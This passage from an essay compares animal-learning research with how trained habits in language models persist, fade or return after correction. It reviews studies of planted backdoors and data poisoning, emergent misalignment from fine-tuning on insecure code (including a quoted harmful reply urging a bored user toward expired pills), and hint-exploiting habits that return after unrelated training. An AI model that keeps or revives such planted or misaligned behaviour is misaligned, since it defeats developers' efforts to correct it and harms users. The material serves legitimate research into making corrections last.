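The new outcome may not have to be pleasant. *Behavioral and neural processes in counterconditioning* describes an experiment by Raes and De Raedt in which replacing the unpleasant outcome with a simple tone reduced people's negative reactions as much as replacing it with a baby's laughter. If this holds more widely, much of counterconditioning's effect may come from giving the learner something new to expect.

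None of these experiments compared partial with continuous reinforcement before the treatment. In Wirz and colleagues' study, for instance, all participants had received shocks on half of the relevant trials. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether a replacement lasts, but not about whether partially rewarded behaviour is harder to replace.

### When the alternative stops paying

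Differential reinforcement has its own form of relapse, called resurgence. Shahan and Sweeney (2011), in *A Model of Resurgence Based on Behavioral Momentum Theory*, define it as the return of an extinguished behaviour when the alternative that replaced it is no longer rewarded. The old behaviour returns even though it is still not rewarded.

Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, describe an experiment by Diaz and others. Rats faced a row of seven levers and earned a reward only for pressing the middle one. They pressed that lever most, and pressed the other levers less the further those were from the middle. The experimenters then stopped rewarding lever presses and rewarded pulling a chain instead. When they stopped rewarding the chain too, the rats went back to the levers for a while and spread their presses across the row much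 as they had in the original training. The rats went back to something specific they had learned, rather than pressing anything within reach as frustrated rats might.

Clinicians worry about resurgence because they treat destructive behaviour in much the same way, for instance by teaching a child to ask for attention instead of hitting. If a parent later stops answering the requests, the hitting can return.

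Ending rewards does not obviously make a network stop a behavior it has learned. Suppose developers reward quick repairs until the model makes them 99 percent of the time, then stop rewarding anything. Under the simplest policy gradient rule, the model keeps making quick repairs.

The common penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model could produce something similar, though, if that copy still has the old habit. Suppose the copy reads the neighbouring files 99 percent of the time, a quick repair earns 1 more than a slow one, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. Training then settles at these odds:

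odds of quick to slow = (1/99) × e^(1/0.1) ≈ 222

The model therefore makes quick repairs about 99.6 percent of the time. If the extra reward stops and training continues, only the penalty is left, and the odds of a quick repair move back towards 1 to 99. The old habit returns even though it earns nothing. Unlike a rat, the model is returning to what the copy did, so where it ends up depends on which copy the developers chose. It makes no further difference whether the habit originally earned its reward every time or only sometimes.

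### Whether partial reward protects against anything besides extinction

Premise 2 can help the argument about fine-tuning only if the partial reinforcement extinction effect has a counterpart for other procedures. It might still be of some use if partially rewarded animals also kept responding longer when they were punished or offered a better alternative.

John Nevin and others have studied this question for decades as behavioural momentum theory, which separates how fast an animal responds from how well its responding survives a disturbance. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare the rate of responding to a moving body's velocity and its resistance to change to the body's mass. The rate alone doesn't show how resistant the responding is, but disturbing it does.

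In a typical experiment, a pigeon pecks a key under two alternating signals. In one experiment, Nevin offered about 60 food rewards an hour under one signal and about 20 under the other, then disrupted the pecking by giving free food between the signals. Pecking fell under both, but always by a smaller proportion under the richer signal. According to Nevin and Grace, the same thing happened without exception when experimenters fed the birds beforehand or stopped the food. Larger rewards had a similar effect to more frequent ones.

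However, some experiments that used drugs to disturb the pigeons found no difference between the signals, as did some that gave extra food while a signal was on.

The theory's equation for extinction shows how these results can coexist with the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Nevin (2012), in *Resistance to extinction and behavioral momentum*, treats extinction as two disturbances at once: responding no longer produces rewards, and the rewards themselves are missing from the scene. In the version that *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* uses, with no alternative on offer, this becomes:

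log₁₀(current rate / original rate) = −*t* × (*c* + *d* × *r*) / √*r*

Here *t* is the time spent in extinction and *r* is the number of rewards per hour the situation used to provide. The term *c* represents the effect of breaking the link between responding and reward, and *d* × *r* represents the effect of the change in the situation, which is larger if it used to provide more rewards. The denominator, √*r*, represents mass.

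If *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.001, with time measured in sessions, a pigeon that used to get 60 rewards an hour would still peck at 21 percent of its original rate after five sessions, while one that used to get 20 would peck at 7 percent.

At very high reward rates, the order reverses. Ignoring eating time, a rat pressing once a second would earn 3,600 rewards an hour if every press were rewarded, and 900 if every fourth press were. After ten sessions of extinction, it would press at 17 percent of its original rate in the first case and 23 percent in the second. With these values, raising the reward rate above 1,000 an hour makes the habit less persistent. Continuous reward gives the habit more mass, but it also makes extinction a much more noticeable change.

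That second effect occurs only in extinction. If an experimenter disturbs the animals in some other way and leaves the rewards in place, *d* × *r* drops out and only the mass matters. By the same formula, a disturbance that halved the pressing of the rat with 900 rewards an hour would leave the rat with 3,600 pressing at 71 percent of its earlier rate. On this theory, partially rewarded behaviour is more fragile than continuously rewarded behaviour, and outlasts it in extinction only because the change is harder to notice. The argument about neural networks holds only if partially rewarded behaviour is the less fragile of the two.

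Bouzas tested this with punishment in 1978. Pigeons pecked for food under a richer and a leaner signal, and occasional shocks followed their pecks equally often under both. Nevin and Grace report that pecking fell by a smaller proportion under the richer signal.

Differential reinforcement, the closest match to fine-tuning, can make the original behavior less frequent but more resistant to disruption. In one experiment by Nevin and others, pigeons earned 15 rewards an hour for pecking the right-hand key under each of two signals. Under one of these signals, they also earned 45 an hour for pecking the left-hand key, and they pecked the right-hand key less. But when the experimenters fed the birds before sessions or stopped all the rewards, right-hand pecking persisted better under that signal than under the one with only 15 rewards an hour. It persisted about as well as under a third signal,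 where pecking the right-hand key alone had earned 60 an hour.

Rewarding the alternative had apparently strengthened the behaviour it competed with. In this theory, mass depends on all the rewards in a situation, whatever the animal does to earn them. Other experimenters found the same pattern when they gave extra rewards regardless of behaviour, including in adults with intellectual disabilities who were sorting objects when someone turned on a television.

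The theory explains resurgence in the same way. If *a* is the rate of reward for the alternative, the equation gains a term *p* × *a* in the numerator, for how strongly the alternative draws the animal away, and *r* becomes *r* + *a* under the square root. Suppose the pigeon that got 60 rewards an hour gets another 60 from the alternative, and *p* is 0.05. After five sessions, the old response has fallen to 1.4 percent of its original rate, compared with 21 percent under extinction alone. If the alternative is then no longer rewarded, the *p* × *a* term disappears, but *a* stays under the square root as added mass. By the sixth session, the old response is back at 26 percent, compared with 15 percent under extinction alone.

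*Behavioral momentum and relapse of extinguished operant responding* (Podlesnik and Shahan, 2009) found that relapse depends on past reward in the way behavioral momentum theory predicts. Extra free rewards under one signal lowered the rate of responding but made it more resistant to extinction. After extinction, responding also returned more strongly under that signal, whether the relapse followed a free reward, a change of surroundings or the end of rewards for an alternative response.

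Clinicians have tried to use this. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 data sets on ways to reduce relapse after treatment for severe destructive behaviour. One strategy is to reward the destructive behaviour only infrequently before treatment begins, in the hope that it will then be easier to eliminate permanently. If intermittent reward always made behaviour harder to extinguish, as the partial reinforcement extinction effect might suggest, this strategy would backfire.

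One problem for momentum theory is that animals can differ in persistence even when the rate of reward is the same, for instance if the rewards came after a delay. *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* compares the theory with a rival account of relapse, in which behaviour follows the relative values of the available options. Some of the human evidence is also limited. In a study by McComas and others, described in *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, three students clicked on buttons for points, and two of them kept clicking longer in extinction where more points had been on offer.

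The theory also doesn't carry over neatly to networks. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper that relates it to reinforcement learning, notes that extra rewards raise the value a learner expects from a situation and so shrink the update that follows the target response. A baseline in a policy gradient method works similarly. This would explain why pigeons peck a key less when pecking another is also rewarded, but not the extra mass, or persistence, that the theory describes. In the two-action network, rewarding quick repairs makes slow ones less likely and doesn't make them more persistent.

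One well-known result does favour the argument. In 1964, Brown and Wagner trained three groups of rats to run down an alley for food. The first group always found food, the second found it half the time, and the third always found food but also got shocks on some trials, weak at first and then stronger. In the tests that followed, some rats from each group got no more food, while others got food and a shock together. The second and third groups kept running better than the first in both tests.

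This doesn't directly contradict Bouzas. His pigeons got food intermittently under both signals, so he compared more reward with less, whereas Brown and Wagner compared partial with continuous reward. Each of his pigeons also experienced both conditions, while each of their rats experienced only one. But momentum theory has difficulty explaining the alley result, because the shocks came with the food still in place and the rats that had been rewarded less often resisted them better.

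The usual explanation extends Amsel's theory, in which partial reward teaches a rat to keep going when it is frustrated. Shocks also make the rat feel bad, so some of that learning transfers to shocks. The transfer was incomplete, since the rats trained with shocks withstood them best.

For a network, the transfer would require a signal of failure in its input that resembles whatever comes later. Text can be such a signal, unlike a penalty in the learning rule. A coding agent that has learned to persist after failed tests might also carry on after other discouraging messages, including a user's complaint that it is reading too many files. Partial success in training would then protect the habit against complaints during use, which are different from extinction, but not against fine-tuning on examples of quick repairs.

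## Whether sporadic reward makes a network's habits last longer

In the two-action example, the habit rewarded half the time disappeared sooner than the one rewarded every time. A large network might behave differently. A direct test would be to teach the same habit to two copies of a model, rewarding it every time in one copy and only some of the time in the other, and see which copy loses the habit first.

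Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether sporadic reward makes a language model's habits last longer. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) comes closest. Schulz knows of no earlier study that varied only how rewards were assigned to a network's outputs and then measured later learning. Most of the other evidence is about behaviours that came up rarely in training but had the same result every time.

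### Small networks that show the effect

Researchers have directly compared partial and constant reward in small networks designed to model animals. Lowe and colleagues reran their model of Kruse and Overmier's two-lever experiment with parts of the network removed to see what the effect depended on.

One of the reduced versions was an actor–critic, a standard reinforcement learning design in which one component predicts reward and another chooses actions. It showed the reverse of the partial reinforcement extinction effect because, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, the always-rewarded response had the stronger connection, which took longer to extinguish.

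The full network linked its prediction of missing rewards to the half-rewarded response. When the rewards stopped, it began to predict missing rewards after both sounds. This kept the half-rewarded response going, but after the other sound it made the network more likely to choose the wrong lever. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting drop in the old response "a sort of counterfeit extinction", because the network was partly switching levers and not just losing that response. Even the full network showed the effect only if it learned to predict missing rewards faster than it changed the link between that prediction and the response.

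Other models produce this effect in different ways. *Uncertainty-Dependent Extinction of Fear Memory in an Amygdala-mPFC Neural Circuit Model* describes a network in which some units become more active only when a shock comes, and others only when an expected shock is omitted. After training with shocks on only some trials, the network's fear response faded slowly and some activity remained. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* explains the effect as a shift in the learner's beliefs about which hidden situation it is in, much as Gershman and colleagues do for animals.

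These models have parts that register when a reward is missing and use that information in later choices. In Lowe and colleagues' network, the effect disappeared without that part. A language model trained by GRPO is not designed with such a part, and nobody has shown that signs of success and failure in its input can make its habits last longer.

### Rewards that don't depend on the answer

Schulz adapted an experiment in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them, by pressing a panel. The next day, most of the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a barrier. Schulz's version pairs two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that start with identical weights.

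In the more tightly controlled of two experiments, the copies trained on a game with two turns, each a choice between A and B. Both trained on the same answers, which Schulz had written in advance. Each of the 64 updates used eight plays of the game, two of which had the answer "B, then A", and exactly two plays earned a reward. For one copy, the rewards always went to "B, then A". For the other, they went to two plays picked without regard to the answers, so every answer, including "B, then A", earned a reward about a quarter of the time.

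Both copies then learned a new game, with three turns and different symbols, by imitating correct answers. Over the first eight updates, the copy whose rewards had followed its answers improved by an average of 8.67 percentage points more than the other copy, and it improved more in all 16 pairs.

The copy with irregular rewards learned something new more slowly. This seems to support the argument about sporadic reward, because replacing an old habit means learning something new. Schulz suggests that a model trained with a noisy grader, which sometimes scores the same answer differently, may need more training the next time someone corrects it.

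However, the irregular rewards given to Schulz's second copy weren't partial reinforcement. Pressing the lever is still the best option for a rat on partial reinforcement, but no answer was better than any other for the second copy. The test also measured how fast the copies learned a new game, not how long they kept answering "B, then A" in the old one. If irregular reward slowed all later learning, it would help to protect every habit in the model, including those that had always earned a reward, but the argument holds only if sporadically rewarded habits are harder to remove than the rest.

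In Schulz's other experiment, which comes a little closer to replacing a habit, the copies chose their own answers. One copy earned a reward 90 percent of the time for "B, then A" and 10 percent of the time for anything else, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Each copy then learned four different answer sequences in a version of the game with new symbols. Across eight independently trained starting models, the copies whose answers had affected their rewards gained an average of 3.02 points more than their twins. But when the new target was the reverse of the old answer, the difference was only 0.61 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. All the copies had been practising that reversed answer in another game, which may have hidden a difference.

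Schulz also trained copies that did no reward learning. The copies with uncontrolled rewards learned about as fast as these, so most of the difference came from consistent rewards speeding up later learning rather than uncontrolled rewards slowing it down. This result is less worrying for a developer than the comparison between the twins suggests. The games lasted only a few turns, and Schulz trained only part of the last four of the model's 28 layers.

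Schulz proposes a follow-up that would reassign rewards at random for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run. This would test the effects of a noisy grader but still wouldn't isolate partial reinforcement, because some rewards would go to answers that hadn't earned them.

### Behaviours that models see rarely

Security researchers have measured how long a behaviour lasts when a model learned it from few examples. They study whether later training removes backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular signal.

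Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a model that had learned to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They compared three training mixes that differed in how densely the planted examples were packed and how often they appeared. Once the model switched languages almost every time under all three mixes, they trained it on ordinary text for at least 1,700 more steps.

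The behaviour faded slowly, and by different amounts in the three mixes. A behaviour's reliability at the end of training therefore doesn't determine how long it will last, and the spacing of the examples may matter. Souly and colleagues decline to say how, because they had only three mixes to compare. The behaviour also dropped faster in one mix than in another at first, but was stronger in that mix after 3,000 steps, so a shorter test would have reversed their ranking.

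They also tracked a behaviour that the model had learned in a few batches near the end of its training. Its success rate fell approximately logarithmically over roughly the next thousand steps. In a logarithmic decline, the rate falls about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so it can drop quickly at first and then slowly for a long time.

Fine-tuning on enough harmless examples could also remove a planted behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 100,000 such examples nearly eliminated the behaviour, regardless of how many planted examples the model had seen.

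Training a competing response took far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had also learned to switch to German, on German questions with English answers, and about 100 examples brought the planted behaviour below 30 percent. The same kind of training brought it almost to zero in the smaller model from the three-mix experiment. The models and training set-ups differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if ordinary text mostly leaves the old response unchanged while a correction competes with it.

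German followed the phrase every time it appeared, so none of this is partial reinforcement. Spreading the examples out changes only how often the phrase appears.

Inconsistent examples are a poor substitute for inconsistent reward because they would produce a weaker habit from the start. A model that learns to predict text learns the proportions in its data, so if German followed the phrase in only half the examples, the model would switch to German about half the time. But a rat that earns food for half its presses can still press almost every time the light comes on.

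*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2023) reports a result that looks even more like the animal effect. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues trained small image classifiers to give a chosen wrong label to pictures with a hidden alteration. They then updated the classifiers repeatedly on clean pictures that gradually changed in angle or colour, and counted how many updates the behaviour lasted with a success rate above 50 percent.

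As the share of altered pictures in the original training increased, the behaviour at first survived more updates. Beyond a certain share it survived fewer, and eventually none, so over part of the range a model that had seen less of the behaviour kept it for longer. This surprised Li and colleagues, whose mathematical analysis of simpler models had implied that more altered pictures would take longer to overcome, and they leave the cause to future work. However, altered pictures always came with the same wrong label, so the experiment varied how common the behaviour was in training, not how consistently it was rewarded.

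In their experiments, how long a planted behaviour lasted depended heavily on the later training. The classifiers lost the behaviour sooner when the pictures changed more or the learning rate was higher. When the learning rate rose to a high peak and fell again within each update, most of the planted behaviours didn't survive even one update, though the classifiers stayed accurate on normal pictures. Behaviours from the original training usually outlasted those that the researchers added in a later update. A developer who found one habit harder to remove than another would have to rule out all these other causes before attributing the difference to the reward schedule.

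### Repetition and forgetting

An experiment on reward schedules would also have to control for factors that affect how fast a model forgets, such as data duplication and batch size. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that each encounter with a fact makes a language model more likely to produce it, and that later training undoes some of the gain. The forgetting followed a power law, so it was fast at first and then slowed. Models trained on duplicated data forgot faster, and models trained with larger batches forgot more slowly.

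If habits work the same way, practising a habit on varied tasks might protect it better than repeating it on one task, whether or not it was rewarded every time.

The timing of exposure also affects retention. *Hubble* (2025) tracked passages that appeared 256 times in the training data. The models' memory of them improved until the last copy appeared and then declined. Models that were given the inserted text only early in training did worse on memory tests at the end than models that were given it only late.

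In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, replacing a small part of the original data with selected documents. They compared the result with the developer's released version, which was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from those replacements. The selected documents came from 7,814 matched pairs, with one document in each pair chosen by coin flip.

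A single exposure to a new document made its tokens (words or pieces of words) only about 2 percent more likely on average. For scientific papers that the model saw up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. Documents from early in the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by its end. Banaei and colleagues then put both versions of the model through the full official post-training, which included imitation, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. On average, 89 percent of the effect from single exposures survived.

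These two percentages are compatible. The early documents were learned at a higher learning rate and followed by a long stretch of training, while the post-training didn't target the documents. Even a faint trace can survive several kinds of further training if none of them counteracts it. The results also suggest that the number of exposures and the time since the last one can affect persistence, and changing the reward schedule can easily change both.

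### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented stray habit in a commercial language model. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the increase didn't seem alarming at first.

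The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The prompt for that personality, called "Nerdy", asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

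The prompt caused part of this, but training had made it worse. OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When staff compared answers to the same problems, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers with neither word in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures became more common in answers with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. This is good evidence that rewarding a habit in one setting can strengthen it in others, which is to be expected because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

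The habit could also reinforce itself. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often, and it was later trained to imitate some of its own answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics in the same way.

OpenAI responded with several changes, which worked in different ways:

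- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. Removing a prompt doesn't change any weights, so this drop doesn't show that the model had lost the habit.
- It removed the reward that favoured creatures from training. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the effect of this.
- It filtered training data containing the creature words. This should stop later models from learning the habit by imitation, but again there is no separate figure.
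- It added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool, after staff noticed them in GPT-5.5. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants the creatures back.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data still contained such mentions. The model was learning the habit from new examples, so its behavior doesn't show what happens to the habit after the reward stops.

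The goblin results also don't show an effect of irregular reward. Answers with creatures tended to score higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets, but that figure doesn't measure what fraction of goblin mentions earned a reward, so it isn't a reinforcement schedule. More importantly, there was no second model that earned a reward for every goblin mention, so nobody can tell whether more consistent reward would have made the habit easier or harder to remove.

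### The missing experiment

An experiment on the reward schedule could start, as Schulz's did, with identical copies of one model. The researchers would choose a harmless habit the model doesn't already have, such as opening each answer with a short restatement of the question. They would reward one copy every time it did this, and another copy a random half of the time. The prompt should not reveal when the habit will be rewarded, or the model could learn to show it only then.

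Changing the reward schedule changes other things too. If both copies practise the habit the same number of times, the always-rewarded copy gets about twice as many rewards and ends up with a stronger habit. If the half-rewarded copy practises longer to make up for this, it gets more training. Using two comparison copies and filling the gaps with unrelated tasks solves this problem.

The table shows what the two-action rule described earlier predicts for such an experiment, with a learning rate of 0.1 and average updates. In the last column, the later training rewards only the alternative.

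| Copy | Tasks that allow the habit | Unrelated tasks | Rewards for the habit | Final strength | Later steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rewarded | 1,000 | 0 | About 470 | 98.9% | About 500 |
| Always rewarded, same number of rewards | 500 | 500 | About 470 | 98.9% | About 500 |
| Always rewarded, same amount of practice | 1,000 | 0 | About 970 | 99.5% | About 1,000 |

The most useful comparison is between the top two rows. If the unrelated tasks are spread evenly through training, both copies get the same number of rewards, at about the same spacing, over the same total number of tasks. The half-rewarded copy also performs the habit hundreds of times without reward. According to the animal theories, these unrewarded occasions should make the habit persist, but under this simple rule they make no difference.

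A real network might not follow the prediction. For example, GRPO keeps strengthening and weakening a half-rewarded habit even when every answer in a group shows it, whereas it stops reinforcing an always-rewarded habit at that point. The opposing updates cancel on average, but they could still disturb other weights, and that effect can't be calculated from the two-action example.

Because the habit may not end up equally strong in every copy, the researchers should also compare versions of the copies that show it at the same rate. They should read the habit's probability directly from the model's output, as Schulz did, rather than estimate it from a few hundred answers. Rates of 99 and 99.9 percent look almost identical in a small sample, but the model at 99 percent would try an alternative ten times as often, which matters a lot if later training can only reward alternatives that the model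 tries.

Each copy would then go through several kinds of later training, always starting from the same saved weights and with the optimizer reset:

- The habit stops earning rewards and nothing else earns any. This is the closest match to extinction, but it needs a learning rule that can respond when every score is zero.
- A different opening earns the reward.
- The model imitates answers that don't have the habit.
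- The model trains on unrelated tasks.

The main measurement would be how many updates it takes for the habit to fall to half its starting rate in each copy. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a similar count in an experiment that would train a language model to follow a rule, then reward it only for completing its task. The researchers should also record the whole decline, since Souly and colleagues' curves crossed.

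Two additions would help to explain any difference. The researchers should train all the copies on an unrelated new task, to see whether irregular reward has made the half-rewarded copy slower to learn in general. They should also run the experiment twice, once with the rewards hidden from the model and once with each score shown in its input before the next attempt. If the half-rewarded habit lasted longer only when the scores were shown, that would point towards the kind of explanation psychologists give for rats. If it lasted longer in both versions, and the half-rewarded copy learned the unrelated task at a normal speed, irregular reward would be protecting the habit in a way that neither the animal theories nor the simple learning rules predict.

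## Whether later training erases a habit or suppresses it

Timing how quickly a habit fades, as the experiment above would do, doesn't show whether the habit has been erased or only suppressed. If a corrected model no longer reads extra files, the correction may have removed whatever in the weights produced the habit. Or it may have left that basis in place, in which case the model would behave the same way until further training or a change of context reactivated the habit. One test is to teach the habit again. If the corrected model learns it faster than a model that never had it, some of the original basis must have survived.

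The experiments below show how well a trained behaviour survives later training and which factors affect this, but none compared partial with constant reward.

### A planted habit, trained away

He, Jiang and colleagues gave language models a bad habit, trained it away in several ways and then checked whether it came back (*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*).

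The researchers trained the models into a habit of following hints. They took multiple-choice questions from a hard general-knowledge test and added hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer E to a senior researcher at MIT, and another looked like a line from a marking program. The training set had 2,000 worked answers. Four-fifths of them were for questions with a hint, and these began with normal reasoning, then mentioned the hint and ended on the wrong letter.

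He and colleagues then gave each model 200 new questions, with and without a hint. Their exploit rate is how often a model switched to the planted wrong answer when given the hint, counting only the questions it got right without the hint. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an exploit rate of 70.3 percent after learning the habit, but its rate was already 26.1 percent before anyone taught it to follow hints.

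All the corrections used questions with misleading hints. For imitation, the model copied worked solutions that ignored the hint. For GRPO, it wrote its own answers and earned a reward for the right letter. The third method, PEARL, which He and colleagues invented, extends GRPO by having the model continue from saved answers that the badly behaved model had written and that were cut off at random points. The model therefore practised reaching the right answer after the reasoning had already begun to go wrong.

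Finally, they trained each corrected model on 6,000 worked reasoning problems that had nothing to do with hints.

| Correction | Exploit rate after the correction | Exploit rate after unrelated reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% |

The rate roughly doubled in each case, although the new training didn't reward following hints. This looks like a suppressed habit coming back. But all the rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1 percent, so the models may only have been drifting back towards that older, milder tendency, and the experiment can't show whether any remnant of the planted habit contributed.

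These percentages also come from a small number of questions. The corrected models got about 115 of the 200 questions right without a hint, so 6.0 percent is about seven questions and 1.7 percent is about two. After the reasoning training, the three models followed the hint on roughly 12, 14 and 4 questions. The evidence that PEARL did better than the other two methods at that point is somewhat stronger than the evidence that hint-following rose under any one method.

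On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, imitation and PEARL worked about as well, but GRPO failed. The exploit rate rose from 71.9 to 79.1 percent, and accuracy on questions without hints fell by half. He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the model's answers, since GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all earn the same score. The Qwen model started out answering only 9.7 percent of questions with hints correctly. If its answers were independent, about two-thirds of groups of four would contain no right answer. One round of imitation before GRPO prevented the failure, which supports this explanation. But GRPO worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which started at only 14.0 percent, so on the same assumption more than half of its groups of four would also have had no right answer. Something else about the smaller model probably contributed.

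The reasoning training then lowered the collapsed model's exploit rate from 79.1 to 4.9 percent and restored its accuracy, which GRPO had failed to do. This training included no examples of hints. Perhaps a model that has practised working through problems is less likely to choose the letter a hint suggests.

The exploit rate can't be the only measure, because it also falls when a model stops giving coherent answers. This happened to Qwen under gradient ascent, which trains directly against the unwanted answers. Its exploit rate fell to 0.3 percent, but its accuracy on questions with hints was also 0.3 percent.

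### A habit without a trigger

The hint-following models misbehaved only when given a hint. He and colleagues also made a model that misbehaved more generally, by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on code with security flaws. Earlier researchers had found that this kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, one reply to a bored user suggested looking for expired pills in the medicine cabinet. A judge model rated 29.5 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

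There was no trigger to build the correction around, so He and colleagues used 500 general examples of safe behaviour. Training the model to imitate them reduced the misaligned share to 3.6 percent. Following imitation with GRPO reduced it to 0.75 percent, and following it with PEARL instead reduced it to zero.

The unrelated reasoning training didn't revive this behaviour. In the model corrected by imitation, the misaligned share fell further, from 3.6 to 0.9 percent, while the models corrected by GRPO and PEARL stayed below 1 percent.

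The methods differed much more clearly after retraining on insecure code. The model corrected by imitation was back at 9.6 percent after 500 examples and 17.4 percent after 6,000. The GRPO model stayed below 1 percent up to 6,000 examples and reached 3.2 percent at 18,000, while the PEARL model stayed at or near zero. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward for GRPO and PEARL and later graded the answers. Those two methods may have partly taught the model to write answers that this judge rates highly, an advantage imitation didn't have.

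### Old abilities under new training

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early support for the idea that fine-tuning suppresses old behaviour without removing it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they used networks small and simple enough to inspect.

Jain and colleagues trained one network to count how often certain letters appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one, and it seems to have learned to do that. It quickly got much worse at its original task, as if it had forgotten how to count a's. But it could count them again after the researchers removed between 5 and 15 of its neurons. They call the small part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper" around the old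 ability.

Retraining the network on its original task also brought the old ability back, at a speed that depended on how much practice with b's the original training had included. With plenty of practice, the network could count a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. With hardly any, it took about 3,000 steps, compared with about 4,500 for a network that had never learned to count a's, so the surviving traces saved only about a third of the work.

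Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic version with small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, and one procedure reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent. A comparison model whose original training data contained no twists also started at 12 percent. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56 percent of stories from the model previously trained to avoid twists had one, compared with 31 percent from the comparison model. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 percent.

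This is close to an ideal test of suppression, because the two models behaved the same at the start but had different training histories. The main weakness is the small amount of data. Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that Jain and colleagues judged only 16 stories for each percentage.

Later researchers found similar problems with unlearning, which aims to make a model lose particular facts, usually for privacy, copyright or safety. A model can recover these facts after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain them, which researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Deeb and Roger in which a model unlearned the answers to a set of business questions, then recovered them after training on subjects such as chemistry.

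Yoon and colleagues tested what kind of harmless data does this. They started with a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, and trained it to stop giving the full names of ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked for other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the unlearned questions.

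Training on the questions with similar wording restored far more. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on other facts about the ten authors didn't restore their names at all, even though the names appeared in that training data. Training on the names of other authors restored the ten authors' names after a few updates. It seems the unlearning mainly taught the model not to answer a certain form of question, and practice at answering that form undid it.

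If habits behave like facts in this respect, the wording of a correction could matter a great deal. Suppose developers train a model to make quick repairs using a thousand requests that all begin "Fix the typo in". Later training on other requests that begin the same way might bring back the extra reading, even if none of those tasks involves typos. Yoon and colleagues recommend paraphrasing the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning them, and report that this makes recovery less likely.

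Another proposal is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and others trained a new network to imitate one that had gone through unlearning. The new network behaved like the old one, but the unlearned ability was harder to restore. The method works only for abilities the old network no longer displays.

### How much training stands behind a behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general reason why further training might undo a correction before it undoes the behaviour being corrected. They compare a model to a row of connected springs, one for each training dataset, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. When the row is pulled, the least stiff spring stretches most. In their theory, further training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's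 size. If the original training used a thousand times as much data as the correction, a little further training should damage the correction about a thousand times as much as it damages the original behaviour.

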